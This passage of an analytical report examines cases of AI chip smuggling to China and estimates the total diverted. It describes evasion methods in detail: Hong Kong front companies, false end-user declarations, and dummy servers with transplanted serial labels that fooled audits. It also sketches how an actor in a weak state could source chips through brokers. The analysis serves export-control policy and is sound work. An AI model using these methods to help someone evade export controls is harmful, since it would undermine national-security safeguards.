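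American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. BIS stopped listing it as a separate destination in 2020, so an H100 needs the same licence for Hong Kong as for Shenzhen. But traders there still have a separate customs service and a freely convertible currency, and the mainland's limits on sending money abroad do not apply. The city also has one of the world's busiest cargo airports, a short drive from Shenzhen.

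A mainland buyer can therefore use a Hong Kong company to pay a foreign seller in dollars and receive the goods. Fortune Global, the buyer of Hsu's second lot, seems to have been set up for this. It is a logistics firm owned on paper by one individual. The Wire China linked it to Shengda, a data-centre logistics company in Shenzhen. Fortune Global's website was registered with a Shengda email address, and one of Fortune Global's suppliers had described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary.

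On 15 January 2025, Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo a $1.5 million deposit. Hao Global's Chinese customers also paid it through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan.

Hong Kong is itself a restricted destination, so the counts here treat chips that arrive there without a licence as delivered, even if nobody has traced them into mainland China.

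### Earthmade Computer: more than $300 million of servers

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small server business near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) lists three charges against him. Prosecutors allege that he and others bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with false documents about the end users, then moved them to China.

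Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, describes one transaction in which Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies don't normally pay for the cargo they carry, and the amount suggests that the 27 servers were one lot among many.

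Those servers cost about $281,000 each, so $300 million would buy nearly 1,070 of them, holding about 8,500 chips. This is only a guide to the order of magnitude, because the equipment was mixed. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) lists A100s, H100s and two gaming graphics cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. Servers with gaming cards are far cheaper, so the same money could have bought more chips but fewer H100s.

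If prosecutors prove their allegations, the Earthmade case would be evidence that a little-known company could deliver thousands of chips over two years. Unlike the Georgia conspirators, Lui allegedly got the chips to China.

### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore's investigation involves more money than any of the American cases above, but less is known about where the chips went. It began with an anonymous tip-off. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided more than 20 locations and arrested nine people. The next day, prosecutors charged three men: Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, who were senior figures in a group of technology companies called Aperia, and Li Ming, a Chinese national.

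The charge was fraud. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but lying to a supplier is a crime there. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Wei and Woon conspired to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The alleged lies ran from November 2023 to February 2025. Li allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. Police say he controlled the company while posing as an employee.

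Two weeks after the first charges, prosecutors told a court that the transactions were worth $390 million (Reuters, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025). Singapore Law Watch splits this into about $250 million for Wei and Woon and $140 million for Li. At Earthmade's price per server, the total would be nearly 1,400 servers and 11,000 chips, assuming every server was an eight-chip machine of similar quality, which nobody has established.

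A later set of charges specifies the number of servers. On 13 November 2026, police announced 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two other Singapore companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that these companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. The purchases ran from May 2024 to February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of fraud.

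If all 917 were eight-chip servers, they held about 7,300 accelerators. The $250 million in Wei and Woon's part of the case works out to about $273,000 a server, close to the price Earthmade paid. The dollar total and the server count may not cover exactly the same sales, but the price suggests that these were AI servers, since ordinary ones cost far less.

#### After Malaysia

The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia. In March 2025, Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that they might contain Nvidia chips and that the authorities did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Singapore asked Malaysia and the United States for help (Gao and Hawkins 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*).

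Twenty months later, the government still lacked much of the information it wanted. A statement by the Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang*, covers the wider inquiry, which includes Megaspeed, a much larger importer of Nvidia hardware. Police needed foreign records to check whether servers had left Malaysia. The ministry says that Super Micro gave limited cooperation and that US authorities gave little help with the company despite repeated requests. Malaysia has since opened its own investigation into hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary.

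A conviction in Singapore would not necessarily establish who the real end user was, because prosecutors can win by proving only that the defendants lied about it.

#### The reported link to DeepSeek

The first charges came a month after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, unsettled investors with a model that seemed to rival the best American ones. US officials were reportedly looking into whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through Singapore. The broadcaster CNA then reported that the fraud case was connected with those inquiries, but Lim (2025) notes in *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling* that CNA did not disclose how it knew.

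Little else connects the case to DeepSeek. Shanmugam did not link it to DeepSeek or any other Chinese buyer. DeepSeek has said that it used A100s and H800s acquired before the rules cut off each chip. Nvidia told Singapore's government that it had no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. Neither company is neutral, but proving them wrong would require evidence that these servers held restricted chips, that they left Malaysia for China, and that DeepSeek was the customer. None of these points has been publicly established. Some of the servers were also sold in February 2025, too late to have trained the model DeepSeek released in January.

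Nvidia's accounts added to the suspicion because they showed revenue from Singapore rising from $2.3 billion to $23.7 billion in two years. These figures are based on where customers receive their invoices. According to a Singaporean minister, goods physically delivered to the country made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. The $23.7 billion therefore cannot be used to estimate how many chips passed through Singapore or were smuggled from there.

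#### Where the prosecution stands

Singapore charged a fourth person, Aperia's chief financial officer Jenny Lim, in April 2026. In July, it brought more fraud and money-laundering charges and prosecuted the first companies, three Aperia firms and Luxuriate Your Life. Wei allegedly spent about S$38 million (US$29 million) in criminal proceeds on a house, which would be more than a tenth of the value of the sales attributed to him and Woon.

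On 6 July, Wei pleaded not guilty to all 11 charges, and the Aperia companies also deny wrongdoing, according to Wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case*. The court sent the cases to further pre-trial conferences. Including Shi and his two companies, Singapore has charged five people and six companies, and it was still adding defendants in mid-November 2026.

### Large orders, smaller consignments

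A buyer can place a large order by paying a small part of the price up front. Hsu's deposit was less than 3 per cent of his $55.6 million order, and the buyers in the Georgia case had paid about 12 per cent when their deal collapsed. A supplier may also agree to deliver in stages, as Lenovo did, so a smuggler can have thousands of chips on order but only a few hundred in transit.

The consignments in these cases vary much less in size than the orders. Janford's shipments averaged 200 A100s. Earthmade's 27 servers held about 216 chips, and Aperia's sales averaged 22 servers, or about 180 chips. Hsu's first lot had up to 480 chips, and the batch stopped in Atlanta had up to 256. Apart from the small shipments in the C4ADS data, smugglers seem to have mostly handled a few dozen servers at a time. Those who allegedly moved thousands of chips did so by repeating such deals over a year or more.

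The gap between orders and deliveries in this record may exaggerate how often smugglers fail. Investigators learn of schemes partly because something goes wrong, such as a supplier getting suspicious, agents opening a crate, or someone sending in a tip. A group that received everything it ordered and then stopped would be less likely to appear here. But orders that a supplier simply refused may never become public, which would have the opposite effect.

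Chip counts in the table are approximate where they are derived from server numbers or sums of money, and each legal entry gives the most recent dated stage of the case. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that the five US prosecutions it examined had produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

| Case | Chips ordered | Chips believed delivered | Model | Route | Period | How it came to light | Legal status |
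|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student courier | 6 | 6 | Nvidia, model unknown | By hand through Singapore | One trip | Journalists | No charges reported |
| C4ADS trade data | Unknown | 350–450, in 50 shipments | Restricted Nvidia chips | Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China | 2023–2025 | Trade records | Research finding, not a prosecution |
| Janford Realtor | About 530 | 400 | A100 delivered; H100 and H200 stopped | Malaysia and Thailand to China | First two shipments: October 2024–January 2025 | US investigation | Four people charged, November 2025 |
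| Keelung | About 1,040 | About 590 | B300 | Taiwan to China | About a year at most | Taiwanese investigation | Nine people indicted, August 2026 |
| Georgia | Up to 4,800 | None known | Controlled chips, model unknown | Thailand to China (planned) | May 2023–February 2024 | Tip from Nvidia and Super Micro | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Over 7,000 | Up to 480 in the first lot; perhaps 2,000 in all | H100 and H200 | Singapore to Hong Kong; later through Canada | October 2024–May 2025 | Detained cargo and a tip | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, October 2025; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
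| Earthmade Computer | Perhaps 8,500 (over $300 million) | Thousands, if the allegations are right | A100, H100 and gaming cards | Malaysia and Singapore to China | 2023–2024 | Shipping and payment records | Owner indicted, September 2026 |
| Singapore fraud case | Perhaps 11,000 ($390 million) | Servers reached Malaysia; no proof of onward delivery | Possibly Nvidia, model unknown | Singapore to Malaysia, then unknown | November 2023–February 2025 | Anonymous tip | Five people and six companies charged; Wei pleaded not guilty, July 2026 |

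## How did two operations reach tens of thousands of chips?

Two further cases are each worth more than all of those above combined. In the first, people inside Super Micro allegedly steered about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a buyer that existed mainly to pass them on to China. In the second, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, largely in the open, and nobody has publicly accounted for about 50,000 of the chips.

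### The Super Micro insiders

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw had co-founded Super Micro in 1993, sat on its board and ran business development. Fortune (2026) describes him as a close confidant of the chief executive, Charles Liang. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the company's Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

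Unusually, the seller allegedly approached the customer. According to the US Department of Justice, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, then told executives at a Southeast Asian company what to order. The indictment calls this buyer Company-1.

Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Before the repacking, a Super Micro employee handling the paperwork would have seen a routine sale to a regular customer.

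Super Micro still had to approve each allocation of servers internally. To get that approval, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false records naming Company-1 as the end user. Both the customer and one of Super Micro's own directors were allegedly misleading its compliance team.

#### How many chips?

Company-1 bought the $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is more than Earthmade allegedly shipped in two years.

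The Justice Department's announcement doesn't give the number of chips. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) lists the models as the H200 and B200. An eight-chip server might have cost from $280,000 (roughly the price in the Earthmade case) to $500,000 (for a B200 machine). At those prices, $510 million would buy 8,000 to 15,000 chips and $2.5 billion would buy 40,000 to 70,000.

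These figures are rough. An FBI official quoted in the announcement mentioned "hundreds of servers", which would mean fewer than 8,000 chips, but prosecutors also say that the defendants needed thousands of dummy servers to cover for the missing ones. A charge of conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers also doesn't establish that all of them arrived. "Tens of thousands" fairly describes how many chips Company-1 bought, but 10,000 is a better guess for how many reached China in those few weeks.

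The AI Diffusion Rule, which was intended to slow the spread of chips, may have led Liaw to rush shipments before companies had to comply with it. Fortune (2026) quotes a message from the indictment in which he offered to ship 512 B200s by February and added, "Let us run fast before May 13!" Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, two days after the date in his message.

#### The dummy servers

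A server builder that sells billions of dollars' worth of machines to one customer will eventually want to inspect them. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared for this by placing thousands of non-working replicas in the buildings where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. By the time Super Micro conducted an audit in August 2025, the real servers had allegedly already gone to China.

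Some of the same replicas were used again for a US Commerce Department check on goods already shipped, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. The serial numbers had to match the sales records, so Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then attached them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

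The replicas could fool the inspectors only because the machines were in storage. Asking to see a few of them running would have exposed the deception at once. The storage was itself suspicious, since AI servers lose value quickly and a real cloud company would want to plug them in. Inspecting a working data centre provides strong evidence, much stronger than inspecting boxes in a warehouse.

News of other arrests seems to have worried the group but not stopped it. Fortune reports that in March 2025 an executive sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and said he was very concerned. In August, a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests. Liaw allegedly replied with sobbing emojis and kept working with Chang and Sun.

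#### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, which China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not settle the dollar figures or what Liaw did.

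Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

The indictment does not charge Super Micro. The company told The Stack that the alleged conduct broke its policies and evaded its compliance controls. Prosecutors also treat the compliance team as a target of the deception. Even so, the controls did little to stop a senior executive, who allegedly got round them for two years.

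### Megaspeed

Megaspeed did not need to hide from its suppliers, because a cloud company with Chinese customers had an ordinary commercial reason to want many chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023 and become a large buyer of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could legally rent computing power there over the internet until November 2026.

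Bloomberg estimated from trade records that Megaspeed's imports were worth at least $4.6 billion and covered at least 136,000 accelerators. That is about $34,000 a chip, or $271,000 for every eight, which is close to the server prices in the Earthmade and Singapore cases, so the value and the chip count are at least consistent with each other.

Nvidia's own count found about 86,000 chips, leaving roughly 50,000 unexplained. If they were all in eight-chip servers, they would fill 6,250 of them.

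The gap does not show that Megaspeed smuggled 50,000 chips. Some may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, and Megaspeed may have sold others lawfully to another company in the region. Trade records can also count a server twice if it enters one country and then moves to another. But a cloud company should know where its own servers are, and 50,000 chips is more than a third of the total, which is a lot to attribute to poor records.

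Nvidia also has a stake in the count, because its reputation suffers if the chips turn out to be in China. An independent count would be more useful. Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its accelerators and verify its compliance with export rules, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Megaspeed is paying for that census, so its value will depend on whether the firm publishes serial numbers and locations, or at least gives them to investigators.

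#### Contracts and deposits

Reuters has since reviewed company records showing $13.3 billion in deals for Nvidia hardware, nearly three times the imports that Bloomberg found. At Megaspeed's average price, that would buy almost 400,000 chips. But some of these deals may never have gone through, as in the Georgia case.

The same records help explain how such a young company could place such large orders. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they include $3.6 billion in deposits from a unit of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. They also include an $804 million order for GB300s, which are current rack-scale systems, from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server builder.

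The deposits could also be innocent, since a customer that wants a lot of computing power may pay in advance so that the cloud company can buy the machines. The deposits show that Megaspeed had a buyer for its capacity, but not whether Alibaba expected to use the chips in Malaysia or receive them in China.

#### After Nvidia stopped selling

US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, US officials and local law enforcement checked the company in person in Singapore, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

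Nvidia says it put Megaspeed on its block list that month, banning further sales and shipments. It did so voluntarily, according to a statement quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Megaspeed was not yet on the Entity List, and BIS had not sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the cut-off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). That is close to the $804 million GB300 order, so the two figures may include some of the same equipment. At $3 million to $4 million a rack, $787 million would buy roughly 200 to 260 racks, or 14,000 to 19,000 chips.

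Nvidia may well have kept its word, since server builders and distributors may already have had stock or outstanding orders. But the imports suggest that a buyer with good connections further down the supply chain can keep receiving many chips after their designer has cut it off.

One GB300 rack, which holds 72 chips, appears to have reached China when it should not have. In late November 2026, reports placed it at a site in Shanghai linked to Megaspeed. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder, said it was a licensed sample shipped to Malaysia in late 2025. How it got from there to China is unconfirmed, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). If the reports are right, someone moved a cabinet weighing more than a tonne across at least one border. But 72 chips are very few compared with the missing 50,000, and this rack may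 not be among them.

#### The inquiries

Singapore and Malaysia have opened investigations into Megaspeed, and the US Justice Department is leading a criminal one, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and takes export controls seriously.

On 23 November 2026, BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse to grant one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had occurred. The listing came roughly two years after the investigation began.

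Congress wants to know why it took so long. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has told the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, and asked for a list of the "is informed" letters that BIS has issued since January 2025. The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

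Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has become more cautious about Megaspeed. In a written statement to the House on 1 December, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he told the Senate only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that a finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the Senate statement.

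Between the two statements, House investigators questioned Huang for 11 hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Huang told the Senate much the same, but neither admission was specifically about Megaspeed.

According to the committee's Republican majority, Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling, though other people at Nvidia may know. Congress is also examining Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. (They are not related.) He denies giving her confidential information and says he did not believe she was a spy.

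Huang also told the Senate that Nvidia was creating the post of chief compliance officer and had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Software that reports from a working chip would be much harder to fool than a person visiting a warehouse, but it would be less useful against an operator who keeps the machines offline.

### Indosat: a large lot without any smuggling

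A company with an established business can get thousands of current AI chips without fake papers or hidden owners. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison is one of Indonesia's largest mobile-phone companies, with around 100 million subscribers. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat had bought 32 GB200 racks for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304, which together have the computing power of nearly 6,000 H100s.

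The seller was Aivres, an American server builder that was not on the Entity List, although its part-owner Inspur was. Indosat kept the servers in Indonesia and rented the capacity to INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. Indonesia was not a restricted destination, and Chinese companies were free to rent chips abroad.

INF Tech thus gained the use of more current-generation accelerators than most of the smugglers in the previous section are known to have delivered, without anyone having to mislabel shipments. This arrangement was far better than smuggling for a buyer who only wants computing power, but it didn't help a buyer who needs the chips in its own building.

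The same deal would now need a licence for two reasons. First, Indonesia is one of the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, and Indosat has no American parent company. Second, the capacity is more than seven times the new threshold for supplying companies headquartered in China. If INF Tech is still renting all of it, Indosat has until mid-February 2027 to get a licence for the rental.

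### What made such large lots possible

All three buyers had a seller willing to treat them as a serious customer, and all three had somebody waiting to use the chips:

| | Super Micro case | Megaspeed | Indosat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | Perhaps 40,000–70,000 | At least 136,000 imported | 2,304 |
| Time | About two years | Since 2023 | One purchase |
| Standing with suppliers | A director and a manager at the seller vouched for the buyer | Major customer, until Nvidia blocked it in June 2025 | Established national telecoms company |
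| Data-centre business | Allegedly faked | Real, at least in part | Real |
| Known source of money | Not established | Included $3.6 billion in deposits from an Alibaba unit | A large company's own resources, with a tenant for the capacity |
| Who wanted the chips | Customers in China, through brokers | Cloud customers, including Chinese companies | INF Tech |

Trust mattered most at the beginning. A new company that asks for 1,000 servers is likely to get more questions about its owners and its building than one that has already bought and paid for 500. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say Company-1 had a shortcut, because insiders could tell it what to order and help it answer the compliance team's questions.

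The waiting customers also helped finance the purchases. A deposit from a large Chinese company can pay for servers that a small intermediary could not afford alone. If the intermediary quickly sells the chips or rents them out, it can put the proceeds towards the next order, so Megaspeed did not need to have all $4.6 billion at once.

Slow enforcement gave both larger operations time to grow. Megaspeed was still importing hardware a year after US officials began investigating it, and Company-1 continued its purchases into 2025 even as news of other smuggling cases made the people involved nervous.

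### What a newcomer in a weak state would lack

An operator in Somalia, Libya or northern Mali that wanted 2,000 B200s would need far less money than Company-1 or Megaspeed did. The chips would cost about $68 million at Megaspeed's average price, or $87 million at the price Indosat paid. A foreign government, a rich backer or perhaps a group that controls a trade in gold or oil could afford that. But the operator would probably have to find most of the money in advance, because no customer like Alibaba would put down a deposit on servers in those places.

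A good reputation with suppliers is harder to get. Liaw was a co-founder and director of Super Micro, and few buyers will find someone in that position willing to help. Prosecutors say the Super Micro insiders wanted to increase sales. A single order of 2,000 chips would be worth less than 4 per cent of what Company-1 spent, so it would give an insider much less reason to take the same risk.

The operator also could not easily point to a plausible data centre at home. A large mobile-phone company in Somalia or Mali might lend its name to an order, but 32 racks would look strange in a country with almost no market for that kind of computing, and the company would risk its relations with the foreign suppliers that keep its network running. A front company in Malaysia or Thailand would look more natural, but since November 2026 a new company there without an American parent has needed a US licence,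 which means more questions.

The operator might have enough time, since even a well-known company under investigation kept receiving chips for more than a year. But chips bought at the start of a two-year effort may no longer be current by the end.

Having no end market also puts an operator who wants to keep the chips at a disadvantage. A smuggler supplying China can sell a delayed shipment to someone else or spread a loss over many deals, but this operator bears the whole loss if customs officers seize a batch.

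The operator could avoid some of these problems by buying from the brokers who already supply China. They have contacts, front companies and freight arrangements, and may not care where the chips end up as long as the customer pays. The operator would have to outbid Chinese buyers and convince the brokers that it was not working for the police. But it would not need Megaspeed's volume. Four lots the size of the one in Liaw's message would total 2,048 B200s.

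## How many chips have been diverted in all?

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It puts the computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips.

The world's stock of AI computing power was then around 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 3 per cent of it had been smuggled to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' holdings, excluding smuggled chips, at just over 5 per cent of the world total. Smuggled chips would therefore make up roughly a third of China's AI computing power once they are included.

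Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled into China tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose less, from 169,000 to 280,000, because about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells, Nvidia's more powerful current generation, which includes the B200 and B300. On these figures, smugglers moved roughly 130,000 to 140,000 Blackwells into China in 2025.

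Epoch AI estimates the number of chips smuggled to China in two ways, first by how many leave the official supply chain and then by how many reach users in China, and combines the results.

### Starting from the cases

For the supply end, Epoch AI listed the public allegations from 2024 and 2025 and left out attempts that had clearly failed. Hsu's order for more than 7,000 chips therefore counts as 1,776, the number that Epoch AI takes from his plea agreement as having reached China. The whole list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents:

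| Alleged operation | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro insiders | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
| Singapore fraud case | 15,600 | 15,600 | 6% |
| Three dealers in press reports | 9,200 | 9,200 | 3% |
| Hao Global, ALX, Janford and two very small cases | 3,800 | 3,500 | 1% |

Some of these conversions from dollars to chips seem to give too many chips. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers held 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, which implies about $250,000 a server. If an H200 server costs $280,000 and a B200 server $500,000, the same money buys only about 51,000 chips, or 90,000 H100-equivalents.

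Epoch AI then makes two corrections. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, so it assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate. Some smuggling also never comes to light, so it divides by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators or journalists have found. Its middle value for that rate is 25 per cent. A simplified version of the calculation is:

282,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 902,000

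With a detection rate of 80 per cent, the result is much lower:

282,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.80 = 282,000

The evidence is the same in both lines, but the answers differ by a factor of more than three. Epoch AI also gives two ranges for the detection rate, 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The narrower range fits better with the note's median of 24.5 per cent, which is the geometric mean of 10 and 60. At 60 per cent, the simplified calculation gives 376,000.

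Epoch AI's actual median for this half of the model is 530,000, well below the 902,000 calculated above, mainly because Epoch discounts the two largest cases separately. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. Taking the middle of both ranges cuts the 282,000 to about 191,000, and the simplified calculation then gives 612,000. The remaining gap probably comes from uncertainty about the smaller cases and from the way the model combines its random draws.

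A quarter of 530,000 is about 130,000, so Epoch AI's central estimate implies that less than half of the computing power on its list reached China.

### Starting from the dealers

The other half of the model multiplies the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. It draws heavily on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

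Press reports and the CNAS researchers' searches pointed to about 70 dealers advertising online in 2024. Some might be fake or run several shops, and others might not advertise at all, so Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150 dealers. They assumed each dealer sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

The ends of the second range differ by a factor of almost 60. An ordinary average would be dominated by the top end, so it makes more sense to use the geometric mean, the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

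√(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5 dealers

√(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565 chips per dealer per year

75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips per year

Ordinary averages would give a total of 574,000 chips a year, from 94 dealers selling about 6,100 each. The result depends mostly on how common large dealers are, which is what outsiders know least about. Grunewald and Fist averaged the sales in news reports and got about 200 chips per dealer per year. At that rate, 75 dealers would sell 15,000 chips a year.

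Reporters had found single transactions of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, which gave grounds for a higher estimate. Gregory Allen's written testimony to the House science committee cites interviews by The Information with people in eight H100 smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of transactions worth more than $100 million. One buyer reportedly paid $50,000 a chip, and at that price $100 million buys 2,000 chips. Dealers of that size clearly exist, but nobody knows how many of the other 60 or so are as large.

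Epoch AI widens the range for the number of dealers in 2025 to between 20 and 200, because there was less reporting that year. It also allows for much larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the US had restricted the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in about three months of that period. One dealer accounted for almost $400 million of that total.

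Epoch AI also adjusts for chips that never pass through a dealer because the end user arranges the smuggling. It assumes that dealers handle about 82 per cent of the total, which would raise the 118,000 above to 144,000. This half of the model gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years combined, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The Financial Times figure of $1 billion offers a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 chips for 2025. Epoch AI converts that sum into about 24,000 chips. At that quarterly pace, the total for the year would be 96,000, about a third of the estimate. The newspaper will not have seen every sale, but much of the estimate still rests on dealers and deals that nobody has described.

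### Combining the two

Epoch AI's combined figure of 660,000 is closer to the 700,000 estimated from dealers than to the 530,000 estimated from cases, even though it gives the cases more weight. This is because its model repeatedly draws one random value from each estimate and averages the two. Both estimates have a long tail of very high values, so a high draw can raise the average much more than a low draw can reduce it.

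Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one half is often averaged with a low draw from the other. That is reasonable if the errors in the two halves are unrelated. But if one half is more accurate and nobody knows which, it would be more cautious to pick one at random for each draw. A rough calculation using this method gives an interval of about 200,000 to 1.9 million. The central figure barely changes, but the stated lower limit of 290,000 looks less reliable.

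### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from the tens of thousands or fewer to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article from a newsletter on Chinese technology, used a similar simulation for 2025 and added the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI compares the results with its own:

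| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | No separate estimate | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | No separate estimate | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | Not covered | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years, H100-equivalents | Not covered | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

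The medians are close given how wide the ranges are. Much of the difference comes from each group's assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes fewer A100s in 2024 than CNAS did, and more Blackwells in 2025 than ChinaTalk did.

ChinaTalk also counts each of the 140,000 CNAS chips as one H100-equivalent, although some were A100s. If it used Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure, its total would be about 415,000.

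The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because each later one builds on the CNAS work and all of them use many of the same news stories. New evidence can also change the estimates substantially. News of the Super Micro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

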